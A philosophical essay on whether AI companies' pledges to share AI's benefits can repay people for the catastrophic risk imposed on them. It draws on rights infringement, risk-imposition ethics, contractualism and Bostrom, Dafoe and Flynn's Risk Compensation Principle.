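# Can sharing AI's benefits repay people for the risk of catastrophe imposed on them?

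## The promises, and the debt they might repay

A benefit-sharing pledge is a promise to pass part of the gains from artificial intelligence to people who do not own the company that earns them. Some pledges come from AI companies or their founders, and others are only proposals from researchers and politicians. They attract more attention because the industry's leaders do not think their product is safe. In May 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic called for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They did so by signing a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and all three companies have continued to develop AI since then.

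The usual defence of continuing to develop AI is that somebody will build it anyway, so careful people should get there before reckless or hostile ones. On this reasoning, a company head may acknowledge a real chance of catastrophe, build AI regardless, and promise that everybody will share in the gains. This exposes people who had no say in the decision to a chance of harm they have not agreed to bear, which philosophers call a risk imposition. Catastrophic risk here means the chance that AI kills very many people, ends humanity or permanently removes human control.

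Suppose the company head is right about the worse actors, and building is the best choice available. A person living under the risk might accept that and still ask what the company owes her. The promise of shared benefits seems like a possible answer.

### What a justified act can leave behind

Her question makes sense only if a justified act can leave something unsettled. Philosophers call this a moral remainder, meaning what a person still owes or should regret after an act that wronged someone, even if the act was justified. The British philosopher Bernard Williams defended the idea for much of his career. One of his examples, which Fives (2024) examines in detail in *Moral obligation as a conclusive reason*, is Agamemnon, the Greek commander in Aeschylus's play who sacrifices his daughter so that his fleet can sail for Troy. Whichever way Agamemnon chooses, he does something wrong and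 has cause for regret. In *Politics and Moral Character*, Williams finds a less drastic version in ordinary political life. When a politician rightly decides to mislead or bully people for a good cause, those people "can justly complain that they have been wronged" even once they understand the reasons. By contrast, someone who breaks a routine promise to save a drowning child owes the other party an explanation, after which any complaint would be unreasonable. Williams thinks a just complaint is especially likely to remain when the act is justified by its good consequences and overrides somebody's right. He also warns that if the possible benefit is big enough, even a small probability of it can seem to justify the act, and the victims may find that they lost their rights "for the sake of an outside chance".

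In *Political Action*, the American political theorist Michael Walzer (1973) makes a stronger version of the same point, which he calls dirty hands: a leader can do the right thing and still be guilty. His main example is a politician who believes that torture is always wrong, but orders the torture of a captured rebel who probably knows where bombs are hidden in apartment buildings across the city. Walzer thinks this politician owes a penalty as well as sorrow: "He commits a determinate crime, and he must pay a determinate penalty". Once he has done so, his hands are about as clean as human hands can be. But hardly anyone is in a position to impose that penalty. Walzer distrusts the leader who suffers in private, since such a man "himself fixes the price he pays". A company that writes its own pledge to share AI's benefits does much the same, however good the pledge is.

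Not everyone accepts that there is a remainder. Fives objects that Williams needs a further step to explain why anyone should regret not acting on a reason that was outweighed by a better one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* illustrates a related objection with Edmund Santurri's example of an army medic who has to amputate a soldier's leg with too little anaesthetic. She will intensely regret the pain, though she has done no wrong. So a bad feeling can be appropriate even when nobody has a complaint, and insisting that the proper feeling is guilt assumes what is in dispute.

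Feelings do seem to be weak evidence that one person has wronged another. But Walzer mentions in a footnote that the philosopher Robert Nozick had described the remainder as a "duty to make reparations". A duty to pay is easier to test than a feeling, because one can look for a case in which nearly everybody agrees that the act was permissible and that the person who did it must pay.

### The cabin in the blizzard

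The standard case comes from the American philosopher Joel Feinberg's *Voluntary Euthanasia and the Inalienable Right to Life* (1977). A backpacker is high in the mountains when an unexpected blizzard puts her life in danger. She finds an empty cabin, locked and boarded up for the winter, smashes a window to get in, and shelters there for three days, eating the owner's food and burning his furniture to keep warm. Feinberg takes it that she is justified in all of this. He also thinks almost everyone would agree that she owes the owner a debt for the food, the window and the furniture. If the owner had no right at stake, she might still feel sympathy for him or offer him charity, but she could hardly have a duty to compensate him.

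Feinberg borrows Judith Thomson's distinction between infringing a right, which is acting against it, and violating a right, which is acting against it unjustly. The hiker infringes the owner's right but does not violate it. Other writers would say more simply that she wrongs him permissibly. Under either description, he had a right, she acted against it for good reason, and she still owes him a debt.

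A rival reading holds that property rights contain an unstated exception for emergencies, so the hiker infringes no right. Feinberg replies that this does not explain the hiker's duty to pay. Spafford (2025), in *Rights Infringement, Compensation, and Luck Egalitarianism*, agrees that this apparent duty is the main evidence for Feinberg's reading, but argues that the duty does not exist.

It is easy to see why the story appeals to someone in the company head's position. The emergency excuses the break-in and the cheque takes care of the rest. Once the owner has a new window and a full larder, he seems to have little left to complain about. There is even some theory behind the thought. Hayenhjelm, in *Compensation as Moral Repair and as Moral Justification for Risks*, cites an argument by Gerald Gaus that compensation can restore the moral balance only where the infringement was justified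 to begin with. If building AI is justified, then, it falls in just the class of acts for which payment is supposed to work. (Feinberg's hiker does a little more than pay, as it happens. He thinks it would be fitting for her to express gratitude to the owner, and regret for the damage.)

This may not fully carry over to AI, because the cases differ in ways that directly affect compensation.

The owner of the cabin survives and can seek compensation for the damage, but the worst AI catastrophe would leave nobody to pay or receive it. Feinberg does discuss a killing, in another example from Thomson. An aggressor has tied an innocent child to the front of a tank, and the man it is approaching can save himself only by blowing up the tank and the child with it. Feinberg says the man would afterwards have a strong obligation to "set things straight somehow with her parents". The parents stand in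 for the child, who is the one with the grievance, and they can do so only if they survive.

Another difficulty is whether the harm can be priced, as a broken window can. The philosopher Lisa Tessman, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia entry summarises, separates moral requirements whose breach some other good can make up for from those whose breach imposes a loss that no one should have to bear and no benefit can offset. Damaging windows and furniture is a breach of the first kind, and ending humanity is presumably one of the second. A small chance of ending humanity is harder to classify, since people do take money for dangerous jobs.

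The hiker did not cause the blizzard, and company heads say much the same about the race to build AI. For any single company this is partly true, since the others would carry on without it. But each company that joins because its rivals are racing also gives those rivals a reason to race. Philosophers who write on moral dilemmas distinguish dilemmas the world imposes from those people bring on themselves, for instance by making two promises they know to be incompatible. If the hiker had helped to cause the storm, she would owe the owner at least as much, and her claim to have acted permissibly would look much weaker. Walzer similarly argues that his politicians have, in an important sense, chosen positions in which they must make such decisions.

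Finally, the hiker pays after her three days of damage are over, so her bill is finite. AI companies are still developing more capable systems, each of which may expose people to risk again, so a payment made today covers past exposure at most. If it is meant to cover future exposure too, it begins to look like a fee for continuing. Because the companies are still acting, there is also time to ask the people affected whether they agree. The hiker could not ask, because she was alone in a storm and the owner was away.

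### Harm, wrong and kinds of payment

The cabin case also does not separate two things that a payment might be for, harm and wrong. Harm is the loss a person suffers. A wrong is the violation of what that person was owed, and it can occur without loss. In Hayenhjelm's example, Olsson steals Anderson's bicycle. A new bicycle makes up for the loss, which could have happened without a crime, but it does not address the theft. If Olsson instead took the bicycle at midnight and put it back before Anderson woke, he would still have wronged Anderson, even though Anderson lost nothing.

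Risk imposition may be like the borrowed bicycle, in that a company that risked people's lives may have wronged them even if the catastrophe never comes and they suffer no loss. Whether money can do anything about such a wrong is disputed. Hayenhjelm describes the standard view as close to what she calls the weak claim, on which compensation repairs harm without fully restoring the moral balance. But she defends a stronger claim, that compensation can be enough to right a wrong, provided that paying it expresses regret and apology.

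Compensation is something given to a person to make up for a loss or a wrong done to them. A driver who backs into a neighbour's fence and pays for the repair is compensating the neighbour. As Spafford states the idea, only the driver acquires a duty to compensate.

Money changes hands for other reasons too. Redistribution moves wealth to make its distribution fairer, whether or not anyone was wronged. Income tax pays for child benefit, for example, though the taxpayers have done nothing to the families that receive it. A gift isn't owed, so a woman who brings soup to a sick neighbour could have stayed at home, and the neighbour would have had no complaint. An insurer pays for a burst pipe because the householder bought a policy, though it had no part in the leak.

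An AI company could send each adult in a country a thousand dollars as a gift, redistribution, insurance or compensation. If the payment is a gift, the company can stop the next year and owe nobody anything. If it is redistribution, the money should probably go to poorer people first, and a rich firm that has never worked on AI has as much reason to contribute. Insurance would need a policy specifying which event triggers a payout. Compensation is the only one of the four whose amount has to reflect what the company did to the recipients, and the only one that leaves part of a debt unpaid if it is too small.

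A kind gesture also does not prove that there was a debt. In an example from Simon Blackburn, which the Stanford Encyclopedia entry also relates, a coach rightly picks Agnes over Belinda for the team and afterwards makes an effort to encourage Belinda and give her tips. The coach does this out of decency and has no debt to repay.

People who pledge to share AI's benefits mostly present their pledges as generosity or fairness. They speak of benefiting humanity or spreading prosperity, and seldom of repaying anyone for danger. Reading a pledge as repayment is therefore an interpretation that needs an argument. It can lead critics to fault a gift for failing to settle a debt the giver never meant to settle, or lead sympathisers to believe a company has compensated people for a risk it has never admitted imposing.

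Whether a pledge can count as repayment depends first on whether exposing people to a risk creates a debt when the harm has not happened and may never happen. If it does, can a share in the benefits repay a share in the risk, which is the idea behind the Risk Compensation Principle, and how large would the repayment have to be?

The next topic is the pledges, which include the Windfall Clause (a proposed binding promise by AI firms to donate part of any extremely large future profits), OpenAI's former cap on its investors' returns and the shares that replaced it, founders' giving, and schemes for public stakes and dividends. What do these pledges commit anyone to, and could anyone enforce them? What is the money for, and who would get it? What is the promise worth in the outcome that people fear most, when there may be nobody left to pay? If the money does arrive, is it a fee for permission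 to go on, or a penalty for an act that remains forbidden? And does it count as repayment if the company never tells the people it put at risk what it did to them, and that it owed them better?

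## Whether a risk creates a debt before anyone is harmed

Before the first nuclear test, in July 1945, some physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that the explosion might start a chain reaction, ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them found this very unlikely, though their report ended by calling further work "highly desirable". The project went ahead with the test, although the people in charge did not know then, as physicists do now, that the atmosphere could not catch fire. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, retells the episode because it resembles the release of new AI models.

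Nobody was harmed by that danger. If the rest of humanity still had a complaint against the people who ran the test, then a risk can create a debt without any harm. If not, an AI company whose systems never cause a catastrophe will have owed nobody anything, however large a risk it took.

Rowe gives a more everyday case in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?* Beth drives home drunk, swerving now and then, and narrowly misses Adam, a pedestrian who never notices her. On several plausible accounts, Beth wrongs Adam, just as the thief who returned the bicycle before morning wronged its owner. Philosophers disagree about whether she also harms him.

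### Is a risk already a harm?

The legal philosopher Claire Finkelstein thinks that exposure to a risk is itself a harm. Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, reports that she distinguishes an outcome-harm, the injury itself, from a risk-harm, which a person suffers through exposure alone. If she is right, the debt is easy to explain, because Adam has already lost something by the time Beth's car has passed him.

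Stephen Perry, another legal philosopher, replies that talk of risk mostly reflects ignorance. Suppose that about 25% of men who breathe a certain dose of a toxin at work develop a severe lung disease. It is natural to say that each worker bears a 25% risk. But each worker either has the bodily traits that let the toxin cause the disease or lacks them, and someone who knew enough could already sort the men into two groups. The figure of 25% is true of the workforce. It adds nothing to the life of a man who was never going to fall ill. Perry's argument relies on the outcome being settled in advance, which is easier to accept for lungs and toxins than for AI, where the outcome depends partly on what people decide to do next. (A determinist would say that those decisions are settled too.)

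Perry nonetheless thinks that imposing a risk can wrong someone. People have a basic interest in not suffering harm, and because this interest is so important, they also have an interest in its security. John Oberdiek agrees that risks are not harms but explains the wrong as a loss of autonomy. A man who digs a hidden pit in a field takes away his neighbour's option of crossing the field safely, even if she never goes that way.

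So the debt exists whether or not Finkelstein is right, but the kind of debt depends on whether exposure to risk is a loss or only a wrong. Money might make up for a loss, but if exposure is only a wrong, the dispute over whether money can right a wrong applies again.

### A right that others can override

The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson assumes that everyone has a prima facie right not to be exposed to risk, meaning one that holds unless something overrides it. He thinks it can be overridden only if the exposure is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the individual who bears the risk. Driving can plausibly meet these conditions, since motorists endanger one another and road transport benefits nearly everyone, including people who don't drive. It would not be enough for a motorist to say that his journeys were good for the economy, because what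 is good overall may be bad for the person he endangers.

Hansson (2004), in *Weighing Risks and Benefits*, describes two ways to weigh risks against benefits. In collectivist weighing, an option is acceptable if the total benefits to everyone outweigh the total risks. In individualist weighing, it is acceptable only if each person's own benefits outweigh the risks to that person.

Collectivist and individualist weighing can disagree. For example, a proposed factory would be worth $100 to each of 99 villagers. The hundredth, Ruth, would gain nothing and, because she lives beside the chimney, would face a 1% chance of an illness as bad for her as losing $500,000. Her expected loss is $5,000 and the other villagers' total gain is $9,900, so collectivist weighing favours the factory. Individualist weighing rules it out because Ruth would bear the risk and receive nothing.

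Suppose each of the other villagers gives Ruth $51. She receives $5,049, and everyone in the village, including Ruth, is $49 better off in expectation. The factory now passes both tests, provided that money can substitute for her health. Unlike Feinberg's hiker, who pays for an act that was already justified, the villagers need to pay Ruth for the factory to be justified.

A company head who argues that AI will do humanity more good than harm is weighing risks and benefits collectively. Individualist weighing requires that each person exposed to the risk come out ahead, including a farmer who may never use AI. Hansson reports that collectivist weighing is standard in conventional risk analysis and individualist weighing in the ethical review of clinical trials, and that the difference seems to come from tradition rather than from anyone's considered argument. The AI industry therefore can't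 claim that a settled principle entitles it to the collectivist test, which is easier to pass. A drug company that wanted to expose volunteers to a comparable danger would face the individualist test.

### The problem of paralysis

A right against risk is problematic because almost everything people do is risky for somebody. Lighting a gas stove in a flat slightly endangers the neighbours, and driving to work slightly endangers other road users. Steigleder observes that an unqualified right would require drastic restrictions on freedom and fundamental changes to society, which philosophers call the problem of paralysis. Besides Hansson's conditions, rights theorists have proposed two main solutions, both of which the philosopher Sune Holm finds inadequate.

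One response is that the right covers only risks above a certain probability. But according to the encyclopedia entry *Risk Ethics*, nobody has proposed a credible way to derive such a threshold, and it would be implausible to set one without regard to the benefits. *Rights, Explanation, and Risks* (McCarthy 1997) gives a case that shows a further problem. Suppose a one-in-100,000 risk of death counts as high and a one-in-a-million risk does not. Smith wants to get rid of a noxious chemical cheaply. If he dumps it in a pond, he exposes one neighbour to the high risk. If he pours it into a river, he exposes a million people to the low one. Only using the pond would infringe anyone's right, although using the river would kill one person on average, 100,000 times the expected deaths from using the pond. A per-person threshold is therefore most lenient when a single decision endangers a great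 many people, as a decision about AI may.

(The more recent paper *Probability, normalcy and the right against risk imposition* looks for an answer in the nature of risk instead. It separates how probable a harm is from how normal it would be, which is roughly a matter of whether its occurrence would call for a special explanation. Company heads who publicly warn of a catastrophe would find it hard to call one abnormal.)

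McCarthy takes the other option, which is to keep the right against every risk, however small, but allow people to infringe it if they compensate. He holds that an infringement is permissible if the good it does sufficiently outweighs the burden on the right-holder, and he measures the burden of a risk by multiplying the size of the harm by its probability. A one-in-ten chance of a ten-unit harm is then as bad as a one-in-a-hundred chance of a hundred-unit harm. A Sunday drive that exposes a roadside resident to a one-in-a-million risk of death needs very little to justify it, but normally no benefit would be large enough to justify exposing someone to high levels of radiation.

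But if every infringement calls for compensation, the Sunday driver seems to owe something to everyone he passes. McCarthy considers two rules for paying them. Under the Direct Payment Rule, the driver pays for the risk itself, whether or not harm occurs. Under the Natural Lottery Rule, he pays only if it does. For someone facing a one-in-ten chance of losing $100, a payment of $10 now has the same expected value as a guarantee of $100 if the loss occurs. McCarthy concludes that the guarantee fully compensates her for bearing the risk, even if she never collects. The Natural Lottery Rule is also far cheaper to administer, and nobody has to know the probability of harm.

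Holm is not persuaded, and compares the guarantee to offering to pay for a lottery ticket only if it wins. Under the Natural Lottery Rule, most people who bear a risk receive nothing, because they escape the harm. Compensating them for the exposure itself would mean paying them directly, which would again make ordinary life impossible.

But this seems unlikely to excuse AI companies. A duty to pay for exposure could paralyze motorists because there are so many of them, imposing so many tiny risks on strangers they could never trace. It could still be workable for AI companies, since only a handful build the most advanced systems, they make a few large decisions a year, and some of their own leaders do not regard the risk as tiny. The Natural Lottery Rule is also attractive here because nobody has a reliable figure for the probability of an AI catastrophe. However, McCarthy's argument requires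 the payment to be guaranteed, and no company can guarantee a payment to people its product has killed.

### Spafford's case against a special duty to pay

The discussion so far has assumed that someone who infringes a right owes compensation that nobody else owes. Spafford calls this the compensation thesis and argues against it with two cases in which one person blamelessly wrongs another. In the first, an unforeseeable computer glitch sends a woman an email from a man's account, asking her to do something and giving her his permission. She does it, and he suffers a great loss. In the second, a woman has seen a picture on the news of a mass murderer who is on a killing spree. The murderer's identical twin, whose car has broken down, walks up to her to ask for help. She mistakes him for the murderer and knocks him unconscious before he can speak.

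Spafford finds three claims about these cases plausible, but they cannot all be true:

- The woman wrongs the man.
- Anyone who wrongs another person must, alone, compensate that person for the costs.
- Making a blameless person bear the whole cost is so unfair that no acceptable theory can require it.

Spafford thinks the first claim must stand, since the man neither consented nor did anything to forfeit his rights. Renée Jorgensen would reject the last claim, because leaving the cost with the victim would be even more unfair. Spafford answers that she has overlooked a third option, which is for the man and the woman to split the cost, and he rejects the claim about compensation instead. If the man's loss is $10,000, each of them should bear $5,000. The woman should also apologise, to recognise that she wronged him and did not merely have bad luck.

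The equal split comes from luck egalitarianism, the theory that one person may justly have less than another only if she made a choice that makes this fair. Spafford argues that the choice counts only if she could have foreseen the losses it led to. If a coyote escapes from a zoo and bites a woman out for a run in a safe part of town, her neighbours should share her loss, but they need not if she was hurt wrestling a coyote for fun.

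An AI developer who has publicly warned of extinction looks much more like the wrestler than like Spafford's blameless wrongdoers, who had no evidence that they were doing anything wrong. Unlike the wrestler, though, the developer also puts other people at risk. In Spafford's fuller theory, which appears in a footnote, the special duty depends on whether a person has reason to expect costs, and he allows that an act can have a positive expected value even when it might foreseeably impose some. A developer with good grounds for expecting AI to do more good than harm might therefore escape the duty.

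But Spafford's alternative can require large payments. When a blameless wrong produces a net gain, he would have the person who gained make good the victim's loss and then split the remainder equally. If two people start out equal, and one gains 100 while the other loses 40, each should end up 30 ahead, so the one who gained hands over 70. A pledge to pass on some of the profits from AI would fall well short of that unless the share were very large. His argument also concerns losses that someone has actually suffered. If no catastrophe comes and exposure to the risk is not itself a loss, there is nothing to split, and the developer owes at most an apology.

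### Fifty cents or half a million dollars

In the contractualism of the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon, an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Each person's objection counts separately, so a small convenience to millions does not justify killing one person. Contractualists disagree about how to weigh objections to risks. Ex ante contractualists consider them before the outcome is known and discount each possible harm by its improbability, while ex post contractualists consider them from the standpoint of the expected outcome and give full weight to the harm that somebody will suffer, even if nobody yet knows who.

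Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, compares the two camps using the case of Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies and who loses an arm to debris from a passing aeroplane. Ten million people live under flight paths without benefiting from the flights, and each has a one-in-a-million lifetime chance of being injured this way. Suppose that $500,000 would fully make up for the injury. Airlines could pay each victim that sum, or they could give everyone under the flight paths fifty cents and the victims nothing more. With about ten victims expected, either scheme costs roughly $5 million.

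Most people would say that Jeb should get the $500,000. Endörfer argues that ex ante contractualists cannot explain why, because both schemes are worth fifty cents to him beforehand, and he would have reason to prefer the flat payment if it rose to a dollar. Yet it seems callous to tell a man who has lost his arm that he has already had his dollar. People's fear of being left without help does not explain why Jeb should get the $500,000, since a slightly larger flat payment would cover that fear too. A general duty to aid the injured does not solve the problem either. If the aid is worth as much as $500,000, ex post contractualists can also permit flying, and ex ante contractualists lose their main advantage, which is that the rival view would forbid too much. If the aid is only a lift to the hospital, the treatment of Jeb still seems callous.

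A small dividend from AI profits, paid to everyone in advance, would be much like the fifty cents. It might be fair payment for exposure to the risk but inadequate compensation for anyone the technology later injured.

Ex post contractualists can demand full compensation for Jeb, but no payment can make up for some harms, such as death. In such cases, Endörfer would generally forbid a practice that is nearly certain to kill someone, and he accepts that this may mean moving flight paths away from houses. He makes an exception where forbidding the practice would lead to more deaths than allowing it. For example, ambulances may speed if doing so kills one person but saves two. An AI company that expects to cure diseases could try the same argument, but it would have to show that it will save more lives than it puts at risk.

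Endörfer counts a harm as foreseeable when the chance that at least one person will suffer it is close to 100%. The flight paths qualify because ten million small, separate risks add up to near certainty. Extinction would kill everyone together, so a 5% chance of extinction is only a 5% chance that anyone dies from it. By this definition, the death of all humanity would not be foreseeable, and ex post contractualists could discount it much as their rivals do, though they disagree about how to discount in such cases. It is odd for the theory that does most for Jeb to become less strict just when the danger extends to everybody. This looks like a reason to revise the definition rather than to worry less about extinction.

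Neither camp thinks payment can excuse everything. Endörfer imagines a rule that lets people load five of a revolver's six chambers, aim at a stranger's legs, and pull the trigger once, provided they pay in full for any injury. Both kinds of contractualist would reject this rule, because some conduct is objectionable in itself, for instance when it threatens people's autonomy.

### Asking everybody

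Häggström's essay begins with you in a taxi with your two closest relatives when the bridge ahead starts to lift for a ship. The driver asks if you want to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but have a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. You say no. Writing in August 2025, before GPT-5 came out, Häggström compares this with the decision facing OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, over its release. He concedes that an AI model may do vastly more good than saving five minutes, but argues that it could also kill eight billion people rather than four, that nobody has reliable odds, and that Altman had asked few or none of the people concerned.

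McCarthy thinks that even someone with a good enough reason to infringe a right should normally seek the holder's consent first, unless asking would be too onerous, as asking eight billion people surely would be. Häggström sees a deeper problem with borrowing informed consent from medicine, where a patient can refuse. If one person's refusal could stop any project that affects everyone, technological progress would halt, which is the problem of paralysis again. But Hansson objects that if refusals do not count, the procedure should no longer be called informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

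Häggström thinks the public should decide collectively whether the companies go ahead with their plans. He expects those plans to upset every part of the labour market and transform society even if there is no catastrophe, and he thinks it would be unjust to proceed without clear democratic consent. Getting that consent would take election campaigns centred on AI risk and voters who understood the subject, and in August 2025 he saw neither.

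A vote of that kind would be much better than a decision by a few executives, but voters in one country can't consent for people in another, who would face the same catastrophe. People who voted against building would also bear a risk they had expressly refused. So even a fair vote might give the companies permission to build without cancelling what they owe those people.

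## The argument that shared benefits repay shared risk

If AI companies owe something to the people they put at risk, a share in AI's benefits is an obvious form of compensation. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) state this idea most clearly in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, which they first circulated in 2016 and published in final form in an Oxford University Press collection in 2020. They ask what good policy would look like if this century brought superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities in nearly every field. They assume, without trying to prove it, that superintelligence will arrive and will carry some risk of human extinction.

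Their example is a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. She would bear her share of the risk anyway, so they think it is only fair that she get a "commensurate portion of the benefits" if AI goes well.

Economists call a cost that one person's decision imposes on someone else an externality, and Bostrom and his co-authors call the girl's exposure a risk externality. They think people often overlook such risks outside AI too, so they generalise the point into a Risk Compensation Principle. Under this principle, policymakers who aim at the public good should consider arranging compensation for people put at risk by others' activities. The compensation is for the "probabilistic harm", which is the chance of an injury rather than the injury itself. It matters most where nobody could or would fully compensate the victim afterwards, for instance because the victim is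 dead or whoever caused the harm has too little money or insurance.

Suppose a firm with $1 million in assets and no insurance stores explosives beside a village, and an explosion would do $100 million of damage. The survivors could recover at most one cent for every dollar they lost, and the dead would recover nothing. If the firm instead pays the villagers while the explosives are there, they get something even if an explosion later kills them or bankrupts the firm. Human extinction is the extreme case, because no one would be left to pay or receive compensation.

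### The steps of the argument

Set out in order, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Building superintelligence would put every living person at some risk of death.
2. Most of these people have no part in the project and have not agreed to it.
3. Fairness requires that people who bear the risk of a project receive a commensurate share of its benefits.
4. So, as far as fairness matters, a path of AI development should compensate everyone it puts at risk, or share its benefits with them.

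Company heads who have signed a statement about the risk of extinction from AI can hardly object to the first step. The second step is true, but the argument depends on it less than one might expect, because the conclusion also covers the engineers and investors who chose to take part. The second step matters because people who agree to a risk can usually negotiate what they get in return. Nobody negotiated with the girl, so her compensation has to be set some other way, and Bostrom and colleagues base it on a norm of fairness.

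The argument therefore depends mostly on the third step, which Bostrom and his co-authors assert rather than derive. It resembles Hansson's individualist weighing, in that each person's benefits must be weighed against that person's risks. But it is unclear what "commensurate" means. Extinction would kill both the girl and the founder of an AI company, so she seems to deserve as much as he does for bearing the risk, even if he also deserves something for his work. A reader who posted *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI* online takes the argument this way and concludes that "everyone should get proportional benefit". Bostrom and his co-authors are less demanding elsewhere in the paper. They ask at one point for "a reasonable degree of compensation or benefit-sharing", and in their list of recommendations only for "some share of the benefit". A dollar a year would satisfy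 the recommendation, though it would be strange to call that amount reasonable.

### A reason to share, but not a licence to build

Bostrom and his co-authors ask which way the prospect of superintelligence should shift a person's views, whatever political or moral position that person starts from. They call this a vector field approach, after diagrams in which an arrow at each point shows a direction of movement, and they do not defend any particular ethical theory. This argument should move people who already care about fairness towards sharing the benefits widely, but it gives people who put no weight on fairness no reason to change their views.

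The argument shows only that sharing the benefits makes a path of AI development better in one respect, not that a company which shares them may impose the risk. The paper makes safety a separate recommendation and gives no way to weigh it against shared benefits, so a company could not use the argument to show that a generous dividend makes up for careless testing. The paper also treats consent separately, and calls it "a hugely important principle". The concern is that a sufficiently persuasive AI could talk almost anyone into almost any deal, in which case a person's agreement might count only if she had a capable AI adviser of her own. If such an AI persuaded the girl to accept a payment, her acceptance would be weak evidence of consent.

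The principle also leaves open who should pay. It is advice to policymakers, who could fund the girl's share from a tax on AI companies or from a general tax on everyone. She would be no worse off under the general tax, but the company that endangered her would pay no more than any other company of its size. In ordinary compensation, the driver who hits the fence pays for it. The argument therefore supports the girl's claim to a share more strongly than it supports a claim against any particular company. A claim against a company needs the further premise that those who create a risk should bear its cost. Many people would accept that premise, but Spafford thinks it often fails when the person who caused the loss was blameless.

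### Payment only if things turn out well

The girl's example differs from the principle that Bostrom and his co-authors draw from it. Under the principle, she receives compensation for the risk of harm, which she bears however things turn out, but in the example she receives benefits only if things turn out well.

A promise to share AI's profits can repay people for risk only if there are profits to share. Suppose a man bets his neighbour's savings at a casino without asking her, and promises her half of anything he wins. If he loses, she is ruined, and if he breaks even, she gets her savings back but nothing for the risk he took with them. Similarly, an AI company might run a serious risk of catastrophe for ten years and then go bankrupt or lose its profits to competition. People would have borne the same risk as if the company had grown very rich, but they would receive nothing for it.

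A share in the benefits would reach the girl only if the harm does not occur, whereas under McCarthy's Natural Lottery Rule people receive money only if it does.

Paying the girl only if things go well makes some sense, because she can't spend money once she is dead. A large enough share of a good outcome could make the gamble worthwhile for her in expectation. An enforceable right today to a share of future profits would also have value before any profits arrived, as a lottery ticket does before the draw, and she might even be able to sell it. She would therefore need to receive the right in advance, but perhaps not the cash.

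But an announcement that a company intends to share its profits gives her no such right, because the company can change its mind. And if she can't sell or borrow against her right, and the catastrophe comes before the cash does, she will have died without getting any use from her compensation. A payment now could have bought her several years of better food or schooling. People who die of ordinary causes before the profits arrive would also go unpaid for the risk they lived under, unless their claims passed to their heirs. So I expect compensation for a risk of harm to require at least some payment, or a claim people can sell, before anyone knows how things turn out.

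### Charging for harm and ignoring benefits

In a footnote, Bostrom and his co-authors warn against applying the principle in a way that discourages useful risk-taking, including many kinds of experiment and innovation. If the people who run an activity have to pay for the harm it does to others but get no credit for the good it does for others, their incentives may be worse than if they neither paid for the harm nor got credit for the good.

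Suppose a laboratory expects to earn $10 million from a new technique. The technique would also cause $15 million of expected harm to people living nearby and bring patients elsewhere $100 million of benefits that the laboratory could not charge for. If nobody makes the laboratory pay for the harm, it goes ahead, and people overall are $95 million better off. If it has to pay for the harm but receives nothing for the benefits to patients, it abandons the technique.

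AI companies could fairly make this point about a charge on risk that ignored the medicines and cheaper goods their systems might produce. But the point is about the company's incentives, and the patients' $100 million does not compensate the neighbours who bear the $15 million. A government that accepted the footnote's argument could pay the laboratory for its benefits to the patients and still ensure that the neighbours were compensated. The warning also applies only to risk-taking that is worth encouraging, and much of the disagreement is about whether racing to build superintelligence qualifies.

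### Reasons to share even if AI were safe

If superintelligence were proved perfectly safe, the girl would no longer have a claim to compensation for risk, but Bostrom and colleagues' other reasons for spreading the benefits would still hold.

One concerns what they call reshuffling. AI that replaced most human labour would shift income from workers to owners of capital, and a single company or country with a large enough lead might end up controlling nearly everything. Wealth might also change hands unpredictably, as some firms made lucky bets and others failed. Bostrom and his co-authors conclude that people who dislike these prospects should want reasonable continuity with the present, including social safety nets. Continuity does little for the girl, who does not have much to preserve. They themselves point out that if everyone swapped places at random, the poor would gain on average.

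Another reason to share the benefits is that nobody knows who will win. An extra thousand dollars means less to a millionaire than to a labourer, so most people should prefer a moderate share for certain to a small chance of an enormous fortune. The same applies to power, since most people would rather control their own life than have a 10% chance of controlling ten lives and a 90% chance of controlling none. While the winners are unknown, it makes sense for everyone to agree to an arrangement like insurance, in which whoever gains most from AI shares some of the gains. This reason weakens as the likely winners become clear, because a company that has pulled ahead has much less use for the insurance.

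Their remaining reason is that generosity could become very cheap. World output in 2017 was about $81 trillion, and an income of $40,000 for every person on Earth would have cost more than $300 trillion. If the world economy doubled about six times, growing to between 50 and 75 times its size depending on the measure, the same income would take only 5% of output. They argue that in a world so rich, whether the wealthy give anything at all matters more than whether they give a lot or a little. This would be true, for example, if a state could end poverty everywhere with 0.1% of its output.

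These reasons support different kinds of payment. Sharing because the winners are unknown is insurance, and sharing because it costs almost nothing is closer to a gift. Unlike the argument from risk, both depend on there being a great deal to share. The argument from risk would be most awkward for a company whose systems were very dangerous and only moderately profitable.

### Before and after the principle

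Bostrom, a philosopher, had already argued for sharing the benefits in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which proposed what he called the common good principle. According to the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 28*, the principle is that people should develop superintelligence only "for the benefit of all of humanity" and to serve widely shared ethical ideals. It appears in a discussion of how rival AI projects might collaborate instead of racing, and it does not mention compensation. Bostrom thought it best to adopt the principle early, while nobody knew who stood to gain most. One member of the reading group replied that everyone would favour it until somebody took the lead.

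The common good principle has had more influence on actual proposals than the Risk Compensation Principle. In a 2019 talk, Cullen O'Keefe, then a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, presented the Windfall Clause as a way to serve the common good principle. He was worried about inequality, the declining value of human labour and the market power of a few firms. He discussed risk mainly as something humanity would have to survive before there was any windfall to distribute.

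More recent work on sharing the benefits of AI follows the same pattern. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) sort the reasons people give for sharing into economic and social development, technological self-determination for poorer countries, and geopolitical advantage. Compensation for risk is not among them. They discuss risk as something that sharing might reduce, for example by giving countries access to AI's benefits only after they accept international safety standards. That may be good policy, but it would be an odd way to repay a debt, since the girl's claim should not depend on whether her government signs a treaty.

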